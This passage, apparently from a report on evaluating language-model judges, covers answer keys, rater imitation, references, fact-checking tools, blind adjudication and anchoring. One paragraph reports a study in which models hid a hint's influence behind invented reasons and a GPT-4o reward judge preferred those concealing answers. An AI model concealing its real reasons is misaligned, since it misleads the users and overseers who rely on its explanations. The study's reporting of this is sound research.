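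Automatic marking can also be too generous. On a multiple-choice question, a model may pick the right letter by luck after a nonsensical argument, and the marking program will count the answer as correct. Frick and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by dropping most questions on which fewer than 10% of the answers were right. Software tests have a similar limit, since they check what a program does on chosen inputs, not whether another programmer could understand or maintain it.

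### A correct key for the wrong question

In Rodrigues (2026), *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, the facts in the answer key were right and the judge followed its instructions, but the score still misled the researcher. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote.

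A model judge received six true facts about the trip and one agent's output, and flagged every fact that the output contradicted. On average, it flagged 28.9% of the facts with no messages and 55.4% with full sharing. One agent's error appeared to have spread to its teammates, and Rodrigues had claimed this in an earlier version of the paper, based on earlier runs.

But the agents often mentioned the wrong destination in order to point out the error. An agent might write that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona. That sentence contains a false value, so the judge flagged it, although the agent was right. Rodrigues therefore had three other model judges sort each wrong value by whether the output asserted it or only attributed it to another source. If M is the rate of all wrong values mentioned, A the rate asserted and T the rate only attributed, then

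M = A + T, and so change in M = change in A + change in T.

| Share of facts on which an output | No messages | Full sharing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| asserts a wrong value (A) | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 points |
| only attributes one to another source (T) | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 points |
| does either (M) | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 points |

The whole increase came from agents reporting the error. The judges found no teammate asserting the wrong destination in the 50 relevant outputs, and 49 of those outputs attributed it to another source. Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim that the error spread.

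A more capable judge would not have prevented this mistake. When Rodrigues scored the three new judges' labels for any mention of a wrong value, they largely reproduced the original result. The criterion was at fault because it covered any statement incompatible with a fact, although the study was about what agents claimed. This was worse than random noise because agents that see more of each other's messages have more errors to report. A developer who used the score to choose between designs would have penalized agents for openly correcting a teammate.

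The corrected figures are provisional. Only ten trials used full sharing, and model judges supplied all the labels, which no human has checked yet. In later trials with Claude models as judges, full sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points when two judges had to agree on each error, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. With Llama models as the agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. Some errors may spread, but far fewer than the first score implied.

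### What checkable correctness leaves out

Answer keys work best for questions with short, definite answers, such as those in exams, mathematics competitions and programming contests. Such questions are a minority of what people ask chatbots. Of the 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons that Frick and colleagues collected, 2,564, or 16%, involved mathematics, and many of those prompts probably had no answer key. Some other requests can be partly checked. For example, a program can confirm that a letter has fewer than 200 words, but not that it has the right tone.

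Ordinary prose also contains facts that aren't in any answer key, and a high score on JudgeBench doesn't guarantee that a judge can check them. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general answers from HaluEval without any supporting evidence. Human raters had labelled half of the answers as containing hallucinations. GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9% on JudgeBench, matched only 56.0% of these labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average confidence was 96%. Some of the labels may be wrong, as some were elsewhere in HaluEval, so the judge may have done better than this score suggests. But an evaluator has no good reason to assume that a judge that marks exam answers well can also check a biography or health advice.

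Scoring for correctness also misses much of an answer's quality. Under an answer key, B, the hesitant answer to the disease question, and C, the clearer one, both get full marks, so a benchmark built like JudgeBench would never pair them. To test whether a judge can tell that C is better, an evaluator needs a label from someone who has considered what the user needed. If the question is only which answer users would rather read, their approval may be the right label.

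## Do judges imitate raters or assess answers?

A judge that picks the right answer may have worked it out or predicted the choice of raters who happen to be right. Easy questions don't show which it did, just as they don't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. A judge that imitates raters repeats their mistakes, while one that assesses answers fails on questions it finds hard. Most judges probably do some of each, since developers train language models on people's preferences as well as on problems with checkable answers.

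### A test on the raters' mistakes

To look for imitation, an evaluator needs items that have both raters' verdicts and independently checked answers. The evaluator then works out two error rates for the judge:

- **e₁** is its error rate on the items raters got wrong.
- **e₀** is its error rate on the items raters got right.

A perfect simulator of these raters has e₁ = 100% and e₀ = 0, since it makes all their mistakes and no others. If a judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, the two rates are equal.

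A gap between the rates doesn't prove imitation, because some items are hard for people and models alike. Suppose a test has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. The raters and the judge each get 10% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Items | Raters wrong | Judge wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 500 hard | 200 | 200 | 80 |
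| All 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 85 |

Over the whole test, the judge fails on 85 of the 250 items that raters got wrong (e₁ = 34%) and on 165 of the 750 that they got right (e₀ = 22%). This gap makes it look like a partial imitator, although it never copied anyone. The gap disappears if the evaluator compares the rates separately for easy and hard items. This comparison requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on these raters or this judge, such as the time experts need for each item.

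In real data, the same items seem to be hard for both people and model judges. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people and two model judges marked the same answers. The people disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the judges agreed. Disagreement between people isn't the same as error, but this result suggests that an evaluator who ignores difficulty will often mistake shared difficulty for imitation.

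The test also needs many items, because people usually prefer the more correct answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people expressed a preference in 57 comparisons, and in 41 of them they chose the answer that a model judge had scored as more correct. Only the other 16 comparisons could help show whether a judge imitates raters or assesses answers.

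An evaluator can get clearer evidence by giving the judge something the raters lacked, such as the right answer or the source of a claim, and checking whether its verdicts improve. A judge that simulates uninformed raters should not change its verdicts. But it could switch to simulating better-informed people, as Christiano and colleagues warned, and this experiment would not detect the switch.

### The question in the prompt

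The prompt can greatly change how often a model picks the more accurate answer. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers, then inserted errors by hand into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o chose the answer without the inserted errors 63% of the time when simply asked for the better text, and 78% of the time when given the prompt from ArenaHard, a chatbot evaluation.

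The long ArenaHard prompt changed the judge's task as well as the question, because the model had to write its own answer first, which it could then check the two texts against. The verdicts may also differ partly because the short prompt led the judge to assess style and the long one facts.

Some evaluators deliberately adjust a judge to imitate raters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) ran three models with and without step-by-step reasoning to find which setting came closest to how 19 undergraduates marked solutions to mathematics problems. That setting is not necessarily the most accurate one. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 stood in for human annotators and had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative verdicts raised its kappa with the majority of the annotators from 0.40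 to 0.48. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted the annotators' verdicts better, and it may also have become a better assessor, but kappa measures only its agreement with the annotators.

A prompt that asks only about correctness can't give the judge knowledge it lacks, and it may not override the preferences the judge learned in training.

### The labels in the training data

A judge fine-tuned on human verdicts inherits their biases and inconsistencies, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) goes furthest towards imitation by training a judge to reproduce the whole distribution of human verdicts on an item. Raters voted 70 to 30 for A, the wrong answer, on the disease question, so a judge that met this goal perfectly would give A 70%.

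Many training sets mix raters' preferences with labels for correctness. The training data for *RightDiff* combined general preference pairs with pairs from mathematics and programming, about 109,000 in all. The researchers kept only the pairs for which a large Qwen model's preference matched the original label. This filter should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes correct labels when the Qwen model is wrong, and keeps wrong labels when the model makes the same mistake.

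A judge trained on preferences can still learn to recognize correct answers, because raters' choices contain a lot of information about correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on carefully curated preference pairs, matched o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. But an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model lost almost 17 points when Li and colleagues gave it wrong answers in a more elaborate style. The same training can evidently teach a reward model both to detect mistakes and to favor elaborate answers.

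Some developers now report the two abilities separately. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) has one table for preference tasks and another for correctness tasks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) cites its model's score of 63.8 on the correctness pairs from Frick and colleagues' benchmark as evidence that the model detects more than style. The score is above the 50 expected from guessing, but no higher than the scores of several 2024 reward models that Frick and colleagues tested.

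### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a judge can recognize a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The markers had the reference answers for the finance questions, and their instructions were to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

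Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, each judge saw a right answer and a wrong one, in both orders, and had to say which was more correct. Krumdick and colleagues sorted the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
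|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had failed, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. The expert reference restored most of the lost agreement on the same questions, so the judges had done worse mainly because they lacked the solution. Wrong answers to these questions might also be harder to spot, since the questions are presumably harder in general.

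The pattern fits a judge that assesses answers using poor information better than one that imitates raters. GPT-4o's results with its own answer as the reference especially support this. Its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly, because it relied on its own wrong answers.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones can answer more of the questions. But the weakness remains, because evaluators want judges for work near the limit of what current models can do. Findeis and colleagues found a similar weakness on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed. Judges based on models of that generation chose between the right solution and GPT-4o's wrong one, and even with a tool for running calculations they were right only about 56% of the time.

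### References and sources

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference, on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over all five judges, kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with one written by GPT-4o that people had confirmed as correct, and 0.69 with one written by an expert. When the researchers altered the expert reference to make it wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. With a reference from an unrelated question it was 0.50, so the drop came from misleading content rather than distraction.

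An evaluator can therefore save experts' time by having them check model-written references instead of writing new ones. Skipping the check is risky. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, they found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false references and found that judges often failed to follow them when they conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway. *Judging Against the Reference* treats departures from the reference as failures, which they are if the evaluator's key defines what counts as right. But an evaluator who wants the truth, and whose key contains mistakes, should welcome them.

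AI judges in 2026 are very accurate when they have a good answer key. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Each judge saw the verified answer and marked another model's answer as correct or incorrect. On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time.

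The researchers' labelling method makes this figure look better than it is. They ran 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort and treated any verdict shared by at least 90% of them as correct, so a mistake made by nearly all the judges would have counted as a correct verdict. This rule settled 553 of the 600 items, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. Arithmetic shows that the average judge must have been wrong on at least 18% of those 47.

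A judge may need more than a reference answer. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault in it in any of three trials. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of prices per square foot.

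The researchers, from the company Hosho, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 on a benchmark of claims and sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so chance is 50%. The worst judge scored 77.5% when given the source, while the best scored 58.7% without it, so using a better judge did not make up for withholding the source.

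When judges assessed news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article removed 82% of the precision they had gained from the article. Many different summaries of an article can be good, and a judge may mistake a true statement for an error because the reference leaves it out. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. It also helped on writing tasks in *RAVEL* (2026), which found that a high-quality reference was the most important part of its judge's set-up. But the aim there was to match experts' ratings of overall quality, and a good example is useful for that.

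Kumar and colleagues then let a model revise its work using the judge's advice. The model's task was to follow a list of checkable instructions that the judge had not seen. The share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70% with the judge's advice, but rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without its advice. Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the bar they had set in advance, so their measurements deserve more weight than their theory.

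### Fact-checking and running code

A judge can also look for evidence itself. Findeis and colleagues built a system that first decides whether a tool would help. For a long factual answer, it breaks the text into single claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. For a program, it runs the code. The judge then reads the results and gives its verdict.

On the pairs of long factual answers, checking raised GPT-4o's score with the short prompt from 63% to 81%. GPT-4o already scored 78% with the ArenaHard prompt, and checking added only two points. Three non-expert raters who judged the same pairs called 18% of them ties and chose the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

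Scoring higher than the average rater doesn't rule out imitation. If three raters made independent errors at the average rate, their majority would be right about 86% of the time, so a judge could reach 81% just by predicting the majority imperfectly. The gain from 63% to 81% is better evidence that the judge assesses answers, because the raters' opinions stayed the same and only the facts available to the judge changed.

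Running code made the largest difference. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 programming contest problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, judges picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time. Code execution raised the accuracy of the judge that used the ArenaHard prompt from 38% to 72%. But on simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the same tool-using system lowered scores by up to nine points.

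### Preferences of the judge's own

A judge that knew nothing about programming should pick the correct program about half the time, so a score of 26% means that something about the incorrect programs must have attracted the judges. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it was the style, because GPT models were judging code by GPT-4. Nobody asked raters about these programs, and they might have liked the incorrect ones too. But other evidence also suggests that judges favour their own kind of text. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted wrong answers more often, on average, when they had written the answers. An expert reference reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that attributes this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, regardless of which model wrote it.

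Judges can also accept too many bad answers, an error that human raters may not share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction or described code that wasn't there. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

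This fault barely shows in overall agreement. The last two columns of the table follow from the rates and the 7.5% share of invalid feedback.

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback caught | Agreement with experts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| At the 96% and 25% marks | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

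Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid feedback than any other judge, but ranking the judges by agreement alone would put it below a program that approves everything. Combining judges helped a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because the judges tended to overlook the same items. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

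These judges weren't imitating the experts, because they accepted feedback that the experts had rejected. Jain and colleagues compared them only with experts, so they may still have been imitating less careful readers. A judge can also be stricter than human raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked answers to legal questions with the official answer supplied. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that the raters had accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one they had rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the official one but left out details.

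Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a judge's leniency, the share of its errors that come from accepting wrong answers, depends heavily on the model and prompt. Replacing a minimal prompt with a detailed one lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy hardly changed. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore make opposite kinds of mistakes on the same set of answers, even when both have the same answer key.

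An outsider can't always tell whether a judge is imitating raters' preferences or has formed its own. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Some responses admitted the hint's influence, and others gave a made-up reason for the same answer. When GPT-4o scored both kinds as a reward model would, it strongly preferred the responses that concealed the influence. In one example, the concealing response got 9 points and the honest one got 0. Chua and Evans suggest that a judge may take the admission for a fabrication, which would be its own mistake. They also suggest that the preference may reflect users' liking for simple, confident explanations, which would be imitation.

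## When a judge and a rater disagree, who is right?

When a model judge rejects an answer that a rater accepted, and the answer is either right or wrong, one of them has made a mistake. An evaluator who treats the rater's verdict as the truth will always blame the judge. Adjudication avoids this assumption by having someone review the item again, more carefully, without knowing who gave which verdict.

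### The adjudication procedure

Li and colleagues wrote a protocol of this kind to settle disputes between GPT-6, JEV and the benchmark labels, and fixed it before anyone reviewed an item. With small changes it works for any judge and any set of raters:

1. **Sort the items by who disagrees with whom.** One judge and one rater give two groups, agreements and disagreements. With two judges and a label, either both judges match the label, one does, or neither does.
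2. **Draw the sample.** Review every disagreement if there are few, or a random sample if there are many. Add a random control set of agreements.
3. **Hide the source of each verdict.** Reviewers see the question, the evidence and the answers in shuffled order. They don't see the label, the judge's verdict or the group an item came from.
4. **Give reviewers time and references.** Li and colleagues allowed reference works, calculators and running code, but no language models, which might make the same mistakes as the judges.
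5. **Let reviewers say that they cannot decide.** They should also be able to mark both answers acceptable, or neither. A forced choice turns doubt into a guess, which then counts as evidence.
6. **Reconcile.** Two people review each item separately, then discuss the items on which they differ. The evaluator keeps their first verdicts as well as the settled one.

Reviewers who know that every item is in dispute will look for faults, and mixing in controls makes them less likely to do so. Controls also provide the only direct evidence of mistakes that the judge and the rater share.

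### What disagreements leave out

Reviewing the cases where the judge and the rater disagree is an efficient way to find out which is more accurate. The judge's lead over the rater in accuracy is d(2w − 1), where d is the share of cases on which they disagree and w is the share of those disagreements in which the judge is right. Reviewing the cases where they agree therefore adds nothing to the comparison.

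Suppose a judge and a rater disagree on 15% of a large set, and reviewers settle 100 of these disputes. The estimate of w is then uncertain by at most about 10 percentage points either way, and the estimated lead by at most about 3. If the reviewers instead checked 100 random items from the whole set, only about 15 would be disputes, and the estimated lead could be off by 7 or 8 points.

But the disputes can't show how accurate either grader is. If both choose the 90% answer to the disease question, the reviewers never see the item. A judge might be right in most of its disputes with the raters and still share many mistakes with them.

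A control set has to be fairly big to rule this out. In the study by Li and colleagues, both judges matched the label on 827 items. The reviewers checked 20 of these, confirmed the label on 18, and couldn't decide on the other two. That is reassuring, but 18 confirmations could easily come from a set in which 10% of the labels are wrong.

### A worked estimate of w

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used disagreement to look for wrong labels in four datasets on factual consistency. Each label records whether a source text supports a generated one. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled 160 examples per dataset. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities to get a single verdict and a confidence level for each example.

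Whenever this combined judge's label differed from the original, two of the researchers reviewed the example separately without seeing either label, then discussed the cases on which they differed. In one example from BEGIN, a dataset of dialogue replies, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply says that she is the nominee in 2016. The original label was "inconsistent", but the combined judge gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the researchers agreed that the reply was consistent.

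On BEGIN, the judge rejected 34.4% of the labels, which is 55 of the 160. The experts found that 21.2% of all the labels were wrong, which is 34. So the judge was right in 34 of 55 disputes:

w = 34 / 55 = 0.62

lead = 0.344 × (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.08

The judge was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the labels. Counting gives the same result, since 34 wins minus 21 losses leaves a net gain of 13 items out of 160. The last two columns of the table show this calculation for all four datasets.

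| Dataset | Labels the judge rejected | Labels found wrong | w | Judge's lead over the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 0.62 | +8 points |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 0.46 | −1 point |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 0.43 | −6 points |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 0.28 | −10 points |

The same judge was better than the labels on one dataset and clearly worse on another, so a value of w measured on one task shouldn't be applied to another. The estimates are also rough. With only 55 disputes, w for BEGIN could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.73, which puts the lead between about zero and 16 points.

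The judge's confidence helps identify wrong labels. When the judge gave a different label a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. These cases are a good place to start when cleaning a dataset, but reviewing only them would bias an estimate of w, because they are the disagreements in which the judge is most likely to be right.

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label on the 105 BEGIN examples that the judge had accepted. If all of those labels are right, the judge is 87% accurate and the labels are 79% accurate. If someone checked 30 of them and found 3 wrong, that would suggest the judge and the labels were both wrong on about 10 of the 105. Both figures would then fall by nearly 7 points, to roughly 80% and 72%, and the judge would still lead by 8 points.

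Reviewing only one judge's objections also favours that judge. Every correction moved a label towards its verdict, so its score could only go up. With the corrected labels, GPT-4, which was part of the combined judge, rose from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, dropped from second to eighth. A model trained on faulty labels may well learn to repeat the faults, and would lose points once they are corrected. But the correction procedure also gave GPT-4 an advantage, and we can't tell from the study how much each effect contributed. A fairer review would include labels that any of the nine models rejected.

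### GPT-6, JEV and the benchmark labels

Li and colleagues reviewed the objections of both judges they were comparing, GPT-6 and JEV. Their audit of 240 HaluEval items was part of a review of 990 items from HaluEval, RewardBench and JudgeBench. At least one judge had rejected the label on 163 of them, and on 108 of these the other judge agreed with the label.

JudgeBench supplied 69 of the 108 disputes. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and couldn't decide on 11. In reasoning, coding and mathematics, they sided with GPT-6 on all 43 disputes they could decide. They favored GPT-6 by smaller margins on RewardBench (17 to 5, with 7 undecided) and HaluEval (8 to 2).

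JEV looked slightly better under the original JudgeBench labels than under the reviewers' verdicts. Of the 60 disputes in which the label matched GPT-6's verdict, the reviewers agreed with the label in 56 and couldn't decide on four. Of the nine in which it matched JEV's, they agreed with the label in one, sided with GPT-6 in one and couldn't decide on seven. GPT-6 led the benchmark by 14.6 points under the original labels and by 16.0 under the reviewers' verdicts.

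On another 55 items, both judges rejected the label. When the two strong judges agreed on HaluEval, they were nearly always right.

| Benchmark | Labels both judges rejected | Label right | Judges right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The assumption would have been a poor one on JudgeBench. Of the 15 cases, the reviewers clearly supported the judges in one and the label in four. Of the ten undecided cases, six had two acceptable answers, two had none, and the reviewers couldn't tell in the other two. So a label that two judges reject is worth reviewing, but the evaluator shouldn't automatically replace it with the judges' verdict.

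Undecided items can make an estimate of w very uncertain. GPT-6 rejected 24 JudgeBench labels. It won two of these disputes and lost five, and 17 stayed undecided. Leaving those out gives w = 2/7, or 0.29. But w would be 0.08 if GPT-6 had lost all 17 and 0.79 if it had won them all, so this review doesn't settle whether GPT-6 or the JudgeBench labels are more accurate. The answer is clear on HaluEval, where the published counts imply that GPT-6 won 28 of its 32 disputes with the labels and only one was undecided.

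In the last step of the review, Li and colleagues used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, where the protocol had called for a second person. An author then settled the 39 items on which Claude and the team member differed. That author had already seen the overall results, though not the labels for single items. On RewardBench, Claude and the team member agreed only 58% of the time (a kappa of 0.29), so the author settled 21 of the 50 items. Nobody else checked the items on which they agreed, so a mistake that both made would have stood. The 57 to 1 result could withstand quite a few wrong labels, but the 17 to 5 result is less secure.

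### A check on human annotations

Human raters sometimes do much worse than expected. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models at marking the exact words in a text that contain an error and giving each error a category, such as "contradictory" or "misleading". The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The human annotators were crowd workers who had passed a qualification test.

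The researchers first checked a sample of the models' annotations by hand, without knowing which model had made each one. The annotations they judged correct overlapped surprisingly little with the crowd workers'. The overlap, measured in characters, was 24% when the category also had to match and 51% when it didn't. Scoring models by their agreement with the crowd would have penalized many correct annotations.

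So they also checked 108 of the human annotations. They judged 49 fully correct (45.3%) and 4 partly correct. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category, 31 were wrong, and they couldn't decide on 7. The models' annotations were fully correct 49.5% of the time, but that figure also covers a second task, on propaganda techniques, so it doesn't show that the models were better.

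This check was small, and seven of the researchers divided the items among themselves, discussing only the unclear ones. Nobody measured how often two of them would have reached the same verdict. The check also covered only errors that the annotators had marked, so it could not reveal errors they had overlooked, just as a review of disagreements can't reveal errors that both sides share.

### The Polish appeal-chamber examination

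The opposite case comes from Poland. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on a case they haven't seen before. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write one under exam conditions. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the results. GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

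| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The totals are out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and the marks for legal provisions are out of 30. GPT-4o would have passed all three models, but the committee failed them all. GPT-4o also put the worst text only 5 points below the best, while the committee put the gap at 29.

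Nobody adjudicated this dispute blind. The committee graded the models' work after the official procedure had ended, so its members probably knew that no human candidate had written it and may have been stricter as a result. But anyone can check some of the faults they found. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, Bielik's judgment was dated earlier than the appeal it was supposed to decide, and GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. A grader who gives a text with invented articles 28 points out of 30 for its use of law has made a mistake, whether or not the committee knew that a model wrote it.

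The committee and GPT-4o were much closer on language, which was graded out of 10. The committee gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 each, and GPT-4o gave them 8 each. The fluent prose also misled the committee's members at first. They thought the judgments looked legally valid, and found the faulty reasoning only when they read more closely. Experts who stopped at a first reading might have confirmed GPT-4o's grades, which is a good reason for a protocol to specify how much time reviewers get.

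Three texts and one older judge can't show how common such failures are. The case is still worrying because GPT-4o failed even though it had the correct analysis, whereas in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment an expert reference had fixed most of the judges' errors. Comparing a long legal argument with a reference is evidently harder than comparing a final figure.

### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict first

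Many evaluation tools save effort by showing a person the judge's score and asking them to correct it if they disagree. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that this produces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value. It cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. Time pressure makes this worse. If developers then use the "corrected" scores as examples for the judge, they give it its own mistakes labeled as human judgments.

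Anchoring inflates w directly. Suppose that a judge is right in exactly half of its disputes with raters, so the two are equally accurate. Reviewers see the judge's verdict first and accept it in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have rejected it. They will therefore side with the judge in 70% of the disputes. If the judge and the raters disagree on 15% of items, the evaluator will report a 6-point accuracy lead for the judge that doesn't exist.

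A written explanation can have the same effect, because the reader follows someone else's reasoning. A reviewer who had just agreed with GPT-4's three correct subtotals for the books could easily accept its wrong total. In Wen and colleagues' study, people accepted more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue for them more convincingly. Reviewers should therefore not see the judge's explanation or the raters' comments until they have reached a verdict.

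A blinded reviewer has to work out each item from scratch, which is slow and tiring when grading a long answer against complicated criteria. University of New Hampshire also points out that unaided people interpret the same criteria differently, overlook relevant information and change their standards as they go along. Blinding also deprives the reviewer of useful leads, since the judge may have spotted a bug that the reviewer would need an hour to find or would never find.

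Reviewing in two stages can recover some of that. The reviewer first records a verdict blind, then reads the explanations from both sides, unlabelled and in random order, and notes the reason for any change of verdict. A failed test or a sentence in the source is a good reason, but a general sense that one explanation sounded better is not. Comparing the two sets of verdicts also shows how strongly the explanations swayed reviewers.

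The New Hampshire page favours a different way to divide the work, which its author is developing. Experts decide which pieces of information a good answer to each request needs, and a language model looks for them in the answers. People don't have to read hundreds of similar texts, and they never see a machine's score. But a model still judges whether a text contains each piece of information, and somebody has to check a sample of those judgments.

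### Four kinds of disagreement

Once reviewers have settled a dispute, the evaluator has to do something about it, and the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater slip | A fact or calculation refutes the rater | Correct the label and rescore every judge |
| Judge slip | A fact or calculation refutes the judge | Keep the label, count the error and look for a pattern |
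| Unclear instruction | Each verdict is right under a different reading of the instruction | Rewrite the instruction and grade the item again |
| Real difference of view | The graders still differ once they agree on the facts and the instruction | Keep both verdicts |

The reply about Hillary Clinton looks like a rater slip, since the source plainly supports it. After correcting such a label, the evaluator has to rescore all the judges, including any that gained a point by matching the wrong label. Training sets are usually too large for people to review. Nahum and colleagues reversed every training label that their combined judge rejected with high confidence, and this improved the model they trained, whereas reversing labels at random made it worse. Their automatic method will also reverse some correct labels, so it is a poor choice for a test set.

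**Judge slips** matter most when they cluster. JEV lost every decided dispute over reasoning, coding and mathematics, so a developer could send such items to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues use a similar system based on JEV's confidence. It accepts JEV's verdict if its probability, averaged over both orders of the answers, is at least 0.9, and otherwise sends the pair to GPT-6. The system sent 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It works less well when JEV is confident but wrong. JEV erred in 7.9% of its confident verdicts when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate.

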